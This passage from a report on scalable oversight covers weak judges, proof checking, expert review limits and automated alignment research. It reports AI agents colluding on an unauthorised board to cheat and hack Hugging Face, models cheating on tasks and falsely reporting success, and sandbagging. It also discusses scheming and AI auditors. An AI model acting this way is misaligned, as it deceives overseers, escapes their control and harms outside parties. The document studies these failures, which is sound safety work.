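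Shared errors also limit a related approach called weak-to-strong generalisation. As *Confirmation bias* describes it, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and test whether the strong model becomes more capable than its supervisor. This can work because the labels only have to bring out knowledge the strong model already has. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that the gains depended heavily on differences between the two models' knowledge.

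### Whether weak models can stand in for people

Weak models are convenient substitutes for human judges, but they may fail for different reasons. The judges in these experiments learned from much the same text as the models they judged, so they may share more of those models' errors than a person would. If so, a person could be a more useful judge than a model with the same accuracy. But people also share weaknesses with one another, and a model can learn to exploit them during training.

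Human and AI judges may also differ in their experience with debate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly but gives them little practice at judging arguments. Their AI judges often favoured an answer because of its position, more so in debates than in other formats. Asking the judges to reason step by step before the verdict made them no better and sometimes worse. People who think before deciding would presumably not have that problem, and in the October 2026 debate study people corrected their judgments where most of the AI judges did not.

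Weak models also differ in the mistakes they make as judges. In the 2026 study of critics, the Qwen and Gemini judges tended to approve too many solutions when they saw no arguments, while Claude Opus 4.5 approved too few. Results from one weak model may therefore not generalize well to another, let alone to people.

Developers can upgrade model judges, but people improve slowly, and this difference matters most in the long run. In the framework of Engels and colleagues, an unaided human judge has a roughly fixed rating. The judge's steeper slope in three of the games then doesn't help, because only the overseen model moves along its curve. In the first row of the table on constant gaps, a regularly upgraded judge keeps winning 64% of the time, but a judge who never improves drops to 15% once the overseen model has gained 400 points.

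A fixed judge can keep up with more capable models only in games where greater capability doesn't make them harder to judge. Debate came closest to this because the debaters' skill at the game stayed flat as their general capability grew, but all the judges in that experiment were AI models.

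## How far experts can check AI in specialised fields, and forecasts of the limit

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can already verify formal proofs, however capable the AI models that write them become. It reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The checker needs no mathematical insight, because a formal proof is a kind of certificate. In the autumn of 2026, checkers confirmed AI proofs of famous conjectures when hardly anyone yet understood the proofs.

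### A proof checked in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

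The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if set theory is sound.

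In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged many of the checks as they finished. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled, and one independent checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with help from Claude Code, but ordinary programs produced the verdicts, and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun those programs.

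### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that the code proves the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives the example of a line of code that formalises the claim that for all natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The claim looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

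Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot that mistake, but longer statements are harder to check. A draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena had not found anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions. The strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

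OpenAI's release of mathematics papers in October shows why readers need to check what statement the Lean code proves. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company posted manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, though none of these three did. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code proved the main results, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

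Checking a proof also doesn't show anyone why the theorem is true. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is NP-hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without AI help. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra what one of the paper's main components was supposed to do, and Astra pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

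Some of this difficulty comes from bad writing, which AI can improve. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mentions that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Gasarch expects people to understand the proofs and write enlightening versions, but says this will take time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

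AI is also making formal proofs much easier to write. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own papers. In mathematics, then, checking correctness may be keeping up with production. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome the technology but warn that rushing to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. The examples from Xena suggest one way this could happen, because unchecked definitions in a large library would make every later statement that uses them harder to trust.

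### How theorists responded

Once a program can settle whether a proof is correct, referees can concentrate on whether it is worth publishing. They also have many more papers to consider. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains the experimental rules it adopted for 2027. AI has made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee feared it would get too many papers to discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

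The rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but reviewers are expected to rely on their own judgment. Each paper needs a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

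So the conference may turn down a correct and important theorem because its authors can't explain it. That is reasonable for a meeting where people come to learn from one another, but it replaces a judgment about the work with a judgment about the author. According to *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*, the video should show that at least one author understands the paper. Judging papers by video could also introduce a systematic error, since it could, as the post warns, hurt authors who aren't native speakers of English.

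Submissions rose despite the limits. STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers, or about 17 for each of the 99 committee members, twice as many as before. If every paper had a video, watching them all once would take 555 to 833 hours.

Hiring committees have a similar problem. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, asks how a department can tell what an author contributed to an AI-assisted paper, and whether the department is rewarding good prompting and access to expensive models. Disclosures of AI use will become less informative once candidates know that committees judge them by what they disclose. Recommendation letters are also less informative now that AI seems to write many of them. Fortnow thinks an AI interviewer could test how well candidates understand their research, but suspects that departments would be uneasy about using one.

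A group of theory faculty has proposed that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. With fewer works to judge, experts could judge each one more carefully. The limit wouldn't help them agree on which three works are excellent, and neither would a proof checker.

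### Science questions that only specialists can answer

In most fields there is no proof checker, so whoever reviews an answer has to know the subject. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) designed *GPQA* to study how people could supervise AI on questions they can't answer themselves. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were pursuing doctorates in those fields. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they spent more than half an hour on a typical question and could search the web freely.

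Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The specialists' score is what people would get if they knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest. For the non-specialists that figure is only 12%, so education, time and a search engine were a poor substitute for training in the field. Checking an AI's answer may be easier than answering from scratch, but the AI's reasons can also mislead a non-specialist.

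In 2023 GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, against 65% for specialists, so specialists could still supervise it. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of questions with particularly well-vetted answers. The specialists' 65% covers a broader set of questions, so the scores are not directly comparable, but it was no longer safe to assume that a specialist working alone would answer more accurately than the model. Sandwiching depends on specialists outperforming the model, so GPQA had stopped being useful for it within about two years.

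### When the answer key is wrong

When models master the existing questions, researchers need harder ones, and the experts who write them make mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Its organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Experts then reviewed the questions, but didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than about five minutes.

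FutureHouse, a research laboratory that builds AI for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in 2025. It used an AI agent to search the literature and human experts to check a sample of the agent's findings, and estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers. A follow-up by the exam's organisers found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in those fields. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions and left 689 as uncertain. The audits used different standards, so their results don't show a trend, but even 18% is high for an exam meant to separate the best models.

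Keeping only the questions that models fail makes the problem worse, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that no model ever matches a wrong key. If models can answer half of the other questions, 9.5% of the questions that survive the filter have wrong keys. If models can answer 90% of them, the share rises to 34%. The exam therefore gets less reliable as models improve, even when the question writers are just as careful.

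Wrong answer keys also limit how long an exam stays informative. If a model misses 50 questions out of 1,000 and 30 of those have wrong keys, only 20 questions still show anything about what it can't do. To tell it apart from a better model, the scarcest and most expensive experts have to write more questions at that level and check them carefully. The company that pays them gets only part of the benefit, since everyone who relies on the scores gains from better questions. The cost of measuring the best models could therefore rise quickly even if no level of capability makes measurement impossible.

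AI can help with this. In the FutureHouse audit, an agent found problems that reviewers had let through, but the reviewers had very little time, so this is weak evidence that the agent was the better judge.

### Physicians and medical advice

Medicine has plenty of experts, but they often disagree. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *HealthBench* from 5,000 realistic health conversations and had 262 physicians write the criteria for grading a model's replies. When several physicians judged whether the same reply met some of these criteria, they agreed on roughly 55% to 75% of the verdicts, depending on the type of criterion. The lower end is close to the 50% that coin tosses would give.

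These physicians judged one criterion at a time, with its wording in front of them, so different weightings of the criteria can't be the only reason they disagreed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that they tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and to split on borderline ones. This fits the studies of human work, where much of the disagreement also came from close cases. Missing context and ambiguous wording made disagreement more likely, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, so better-written questions might remove some of the disagreement.

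HealthBench gives a more direct sign that models were overtaking their judges. Arora and colleagues asked physicians to write replies while looking at a model's replies. The physicians could improve on the replies of OpenAI's September 2024 models, but on average they could not improve on those of its April 2025 models, from about seven months later. A model scored the replies using rubrics, so improvements the rubrics didn't cover would not have counted. A physician who can't improve a reply might also still notice a dangerous error in it.

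### How quickly review could fall behind

Forecasting when experts will no longer be able to check AI's work requires assumptions about both how fast the work grows and how review changes. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person H hours, and that this length doubles every T months. Each task gets a fixed R hours of review, and reviewers start missing too many faults when they have less than a share m of the time a person would need to do the work. Review then becomes inadequate after

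months = T × log₂(R / (m × H)).

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports METR's November 2026 figures, which show that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (H ≈ 40 hours) and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If reviewers get ten hours per task, they have a quarter of the production time, close to the share that GDPval's graders needed. No study shows how much time is too little, so let m be 5%. Then review becomes inadequate after 3.6 × log₂(5) ≈ 8.4 months, at the end of July 2027.

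| Assumption | Months from November 2026 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review time fixed at ten hours | 8.4 | July 2027 |
| AI makes reviewers twice as fast, once | 12.0 | November 2027 |
| AI doubles reviewers' speed every 7.2 months | 16.7 | April 2028 |
| AI doubles reviewers' speed every 3.6 months | never | never |
| Review takes a constant quarter of production time | never | never |

A single improvement in reviewers' tools, however large, only postpones the date. Doubling the review time, doubling reviewers' speed or halving m each postpones it by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. The limit disappears only if the help reviewers get stays accurate and keeps improving as fast as the models do.

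If review takes a constant share of production time, it never becomes too shallow, but the hours grow. As tasks get longer, review would go from ten hours per task now to 40 hours in late June 2027 and about 100 hours a year from now. A reviewer who can now check four tasks a week could then check one every two and a half weeks. The limit would be the number of qualified reviewers, and training a new specialist takes many times as long as review hours take to double.

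### How firm these dates are

The growth rate is the most reliable part of the calculation. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. Using that estimate would move the first date in the table from July to September 2027. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

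The current length of tasks is much less certain. In the same reanalysis, a plausible systematic error in the human times changed it by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which puts the date anywhere from March to December 2027. METR also had trouble finding tasks hard enough for the newest models. Since May 2026, it had warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

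Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between length and difficulty was much more regular. That gives forecasts some support, but nobody can check whether the pattern continues at lengths the tests don't include.

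A bigger objection is that METR's main figures come mostly from software tasks with clear criteria that a computer can check, which are the tasks where human review matters least. METR says agents do substantially worse when people score their work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests in the November update that required more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So experts could still fault the models' work in the areas where the simple calculation would matter most.

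Naam (2026) makes a similar objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's scale were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If H were 33 times shorter, the date in the first row would move to February 2029, even with the same doubling time. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts from June to October, which would push the date back further.

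The calculation is therefore useful for comparing assumptions but is not a prediction for 2027. It also treats a task as a single block of work. METR chooses tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts, but a reviewer can often check a plan or an early draft before the AI continues. Ten hours of review during the task could therefore be more useful than ten hours at the end.

### Forecasts that people have made

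In January 2025, Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* predicted that AI would "in the near future" translate well-written proofs into Lean, leaving referees more time to judge whether a result merited publication. The forecast was loose and gave no date, but it has largely come true in less than two years. The piece also suggested that journals might come to require verified proofs, but the 2027 rules for the STOC conference ask for a video, not a formal proof.

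The STOC committee made a more precise forecast of 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without its new rules. It had good evidence, including increases of 50% and 66% at two related conferences, and was forecasting only a few months ahead. The actual number was 4% above the top of the range.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching and now works at METR, forecast how long a task the best AI would be able to do by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 then had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was less certain than the forecast. The time horizon of a working week reported in November is close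 to the top of Cotra's central range, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

None of these forecasts includes a date when experts will stop being able to judge AI's work. Jan Leike gives a condition under which he expects training on human preferences to start failing, but no date. The numerical forecasts cover how many papers will arrive or how long a task AI can do, because people can count papers and time tasks. Nobody has a comparable series of measurements of experts' accuracy on successive models, and without one, a dated forecast of the limit is mostly a guess about m.

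### Feedback that arrives late

In some fields, later events show who was right, even if no expert could tell at the time. Weather forecasters find out within days. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, and an investment eventually makes or loses money, but both may take years. Engineers may wait decades for the flood that tests a dam's safety margin. A philosophical argument, a historical interpretation or a legal memorandum in a case that settles may never have a decisive outcome.

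Late feedback is of limited use for supervising models that change quickly. If METR's trend continued, the length of tasks AI can do would double ten times during a three-year trial, a thousandfold increase. The trial would then provide reliable evidence about a system no longer in use. Newsroom America notes that training is also harder to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

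Outcomes are also noisy. If one AI's treatment recommendations succeed 60% of the time and another's 65%, a hospital would need to test each system on about 1,500 patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference. And outcomes exist only for options that somebody tried, so the NIH, for example, can't learn what its rejected grant applications would have produced.

In fields where results take years, researchers could measure judges' accuracy sooner by having them rank old forecasts, drug candidates or research plans whose results are now known. The judges mustn't already know those results, which is hard to ensure for human specialists and harder for models trained on text that reports them.

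## What follows for scalable oversight

Of the three causes of difficulty, systematic error matters most for safety. Misranking close candidates does little harm. More judging reduces random error but not systematic error, which training makes worse.

Much of the disagreement among experts about excellent work seems to arise when candidates are close in quality. This disagreement matters more to a conference picking its best papers than to a developer trying to keep out unacceptable work. The developer's main danger is faults that all the judges overlook.

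### Faults that every judge misses

Repeated checks work very well when judges miss different things. If each judge misses 10% of serious faults at random, two judges together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. Suppose instead that a share c of the faults is invisible to every judge, and that each judge misses a share m of the rest. Then n judges together miss

c + (1 − c)mⁿ.

If c is 5% and m is 10%, one judge misses 14.5% of the faults, two together miss 6.0%, and three together miss 5.1%. Adding more judges can't reduce the share missed below 5%.

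If 5% of a model's faults are invisible, and training removes nine tenths of the visible faults but none of the invisible ones, the total falls by about 86%. The model is better, but invisible faults now make up 34% of those that remain. A developer who rejects less and less of the model's work may also start trusting it with more important tasks, where each remaining fault does more harm.

A fault that evaluators miss does more harm if nobody can correct it later. A company can usually fix a bug after customers complain. But if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they might not get a chance to correct the mistake, and they may soon rely on AI to help make that judgment.

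### Handing alignment research to AI

A leading proposal for aligning superintelligence is to have AI agents do a growing share of the research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper for UK AISI, examines this plan. Under the plan, people first build agents that can run alignment experiments and confirm that the agents aren't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). These agents then help gather evidence about the next generation. If the evidence is good enough, the new generation joins the research, and people hand over primary responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

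Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. The hope is that the capability gap stays small at every step. But an error at one step carries over into the next, as in the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues modelled.

Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the agents aren't scheming and ask what could still go wrong. They worry that an assessment could look compelling but be mistaken, because producing one involves fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success. The fuzzy tasks that matter here are those where human judgement errs systematically.

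One such task is deciding what the evidence measures. Researchers can't safely test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much a good result on a stand-in reveals about the system itself.

People make mistakes at this too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's research mistakes would be harder to catch. The best supported is optimisation pressure. Training on reviewers' approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, and the same selection made judges less accurate in the experiments on training.

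AI may also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't make and a reviewer wouldn't look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. That error is easy to fix once somebody notices it. But models can also recognise an author from subtle clues in a text, so similar leaks could occur in places that no reviewer would think to check.

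Another reason is that errors in AI research are more correlated than errors in human research. Copies of one model share weights, training data and the biases of the reward that trained them, so they may all repeat an error that different people wouldn't all make. Agents can also produce more research than people can review carefully, with more hidden connections between the results. Finally, the solution for a superintelligent system may depend on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because it uses unfamiliar concepts or patterns that a model has learned from huge amounts of data.

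Some of these reasons are weaker than others. An alien mistake could be easier to spot than a human one because it is odd. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and a developer who knows that a task is impossible can recognise any claim of success as false. Their argument is about work where the developer has no such clue, and they give no counts of undetected errors in human and AI research that would allow a comparison.

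Such a count is possible if someone plants the errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. That would measure how well reviewers catch deliberate sabotage and give some idea of which honest mistakes they might miss.

### When ten papers count as one

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, so they may all fail together if that theory is wrong.

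For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance the agent is scheming before reading the ten papers, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the chance falls to about one in 240,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would produce the same results as a safe one. The papers can then lower the odds by a factor of at most about ten, so the chance of scheming falls only to 2.4%, or one in 41. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

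The developer could correct for this after noticing the shared theory. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that some dependencies will go unnoticed, and that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the sum, but the developer would have to trust whoever chose them, possibly an agent.

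AI research could also spread an error through the scores it uses. People currently invent most of the scores that automated researchers try to raise. If agents invent them too, a hidden flaw in a score will affect all the research that optimises for it.

### Research that is easier to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he concludes that there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, though several kinds of failure remain plausible. He is optimistic because some research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. The table lists his three kinds of research, from easiest to hardest to evaluate.

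| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number-go-up" | Whether a clear, quantitative measure improved | Much of the work on making AI more capable |
| Normal science | Experiments, new predictions and, in mathematics, proofs | Biology, physics, mathematics, much empirical alignment research |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking about it | Philosophy, futurism, some alignment research |

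People have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one in conceptual fields. Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical alignment research first and use it to improve how people evaluate everything else. For instance, automated researchers could run thousands of tests of debate, or study how models trained on checkable work behave on work that people can't check. Evaluators could then assess how a piece of research was produced as well as the research itself.

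He also takes some comfort in other fields having the same problem. Companies that want AI to do biology or engineering must learn to evaluate its work, so they will spend heavily on solutions that alignment researchers can use. But those solutions might arrive too late if AI speeds up AI research before it transforms the other sciences. He doubts that AI help can extend people's ability to evaluate work without limit, and finds it hard to imagine ordinary online workers using it to evaluate new research in string theory.

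A recent experiment supports the first part of this plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, aiming for better scores on public safety benchmarks without much loss of general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help.

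This is close to what Carlsmith calls number-go-up research, and the researchers chose it partly because they could use a benchmark to tell whether a fix works. It is good evidence that AI can repair faults that people already know how to measure, but it doesn't show whether AI could identify faults that nobody has thought to measure.

Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that empirical research can be neatly separated from fuzzy judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, and how to interpret and present the results. Each choice looks minor but affects what the experiment shows. Carlsmith's plan works best if people can review these choices separately, or if later experiments expose the bad ones before anyone relies on them.

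### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

Later experiments may not be able to do this for the question that matters most. Charlie Griffin's note for colleagues at UK AISI, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but the drug may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the results may not hold in patients.

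AI companies can usually get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback on capability. A good research idea eventually improves benchmark scores, even if nobody can tell that it's good just by reading it, and a good document on company culture might raise profits. Griffin claims only that this feedback does no great harm, not that making AI more capable is safe. Alignment is different because nobody can test a superintelligent system by deploying it and adjusting the weights after a catastrophe. Rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators is safe, but it invites the systematic errors that evaluators make.

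The disagreement between the optimists and the pessimists therefore depends largely on whether safe experiments can resemble the real case closely enough. Tests on weaker models are safe, and misbehaviour in those models is often easy to see because their intentions tend to appear in their reasoning. But someone still has to judge whether a method that works on weaker models will work on systems more capable than people.

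### Where Yudkowsky and Irving part

In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of efforts to build superintelligence, debated Geoffrey Irving at an alignment conference. Irving co-invented AI debate, co-authored the UK AISI paper, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. They began by stating beliefs they thought the other might reject and showing with their hands how far they disagreed. According to gustaf (2026), *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot achieve "superalignment", the alignment of superintelligent systems, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

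Irving disagrees despite having doubts about existing methods. In an 80,000 Hours interview that Reed recorded two months earlier, Irving said the main AI companies are combining training for good character with scalable oversight and close monitoring. He thought this could work but called it "very dicey", and said that no scalable oversight method now in use definitely works at scale.

His main reason is that all the evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. He expects a shift once models pass human ability, and nobody has data from beyond that point. He compares training a model with a judge who doesn't improve to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program soon learns tricks that beat that opponent, picks up bad habits, and loses badly to a strong player.

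Irving mentions a smaller example from Sparrow, an older DeepMind chatbot. It had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but after the team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. He accepts that better models probably generalise better, but thinks developers rely on this too much.

He also takes little reassurance from existing experiments. When current models debate, their accuracy falls after a couple of turns, whereas people can argue through dozens of points. Experiments with such debaters can't show what a far more capable one would do. In an online comment, Irving adds that the oversight experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too weak to detect that problem, so their failure to find it is little evidence that it won't occur.

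He proposes looking for such obstacles in advance, using mathematical models of superintelligent systems and small experiments, each designed to reproduce one obstacle. Resolution is pursuing several approaches at once and doesn't need all of them to succeed. Yudkowsky generally has little patience with such proposals. His essay *Cat-Belling Problems*, mostly drafted in 2021, explains why he looks bored when people describe their schemes for aligning superintelligence. The title refers to the fable in which mice agree that the cat should wear a bell, but none of them can put it on.

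Irving and Yudkowsky both regard the present methods as unproven. They disagree about whether existing institutions can find and apply better ones. No current experiment on judges can settle that, but results could provide evidence. A protocol that overcomes obfuscated arguments both in theory and with human judges would support Irving. Yudkowsky's view would look more plausible if each repair led to another obstacle, as happened in the early debate experiments.

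Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will solve the problem as they improve.

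That fits the experiments in which a stronger judge held up far better under training than a weak one. But a few generations may pass quickly. Christiano, speaking in a personal capacity, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if development doesn't slow. He also doubts that AI companies assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong. If he is right, better graders are most valuable for the work they make possible in the meantime, including alignment research done by AI.

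### An investigation that AI agents carried out

An incident in July 2026 showed what happens when people have too much to judge and must delegate the judging. On 8 July, agents that OpenAI was running set up an unauthorised message board and used it to share ways of cheating on their tasks. On 11 July they began to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt learned during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

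The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if the average were one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, more than 30 working years. The message board held another 1.2 million fragments of files. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators spent about $400,000 on AI usage, or around $300 per transcript. OpenAI had to raise the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

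METR warned that its team had to delegate heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents" because of the investigation's scale. Those agents may have made errors that nobody caught, and their biases probably influenced the investigators' impressions. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The methods would not have worked if the analysis agents had been deliberately deceptive.

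Semafor describes a case in which a second AI judge made the verdict worse, as one would expect when judges share an error. An attacking agent had used stolen credentials as part of an attempt to fool Hugging Face, and an AI analyst failed to identify this clearly as malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the agents were plotting.

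The investigators could still check an accusation by reading the relevant passage of a transcript, but they had no passage to check when the AI analysts had excused or overlooked an offence. Their findings are therefore more reliable about what the agents did than about what they didn't do.

Hall and Thompson then measured how well AI auditors detect misbehaviour in transcripts that people had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the cases in which a model hid its abilities. Researchers had created most of these hidden-ability cases by telling the model to underperform and then deleting the instruction from the record, so real cases may be harder to spot.

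Even these good results leave a lot of work for people. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain a model hiding its abilities. The auditor catches 80 of the 100 cases and raises 495 false alarms, so only 14% of its flags are real, and it misses 20 cases. It is much more useful for estimating how common the behaviour is, because known error rates can be corrected for:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

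Here that is (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%, which is the true rate. But the correction fails if the auditor is more lenient in practice than in the test. If it catches only 40% of the cases, it flags 5.35% of the transcripts and the formula gives 0.47%, less than half the true rate. So somebody has to keep checking the auditor on new cases with known answers.

### Splitting hard questions into easier ones

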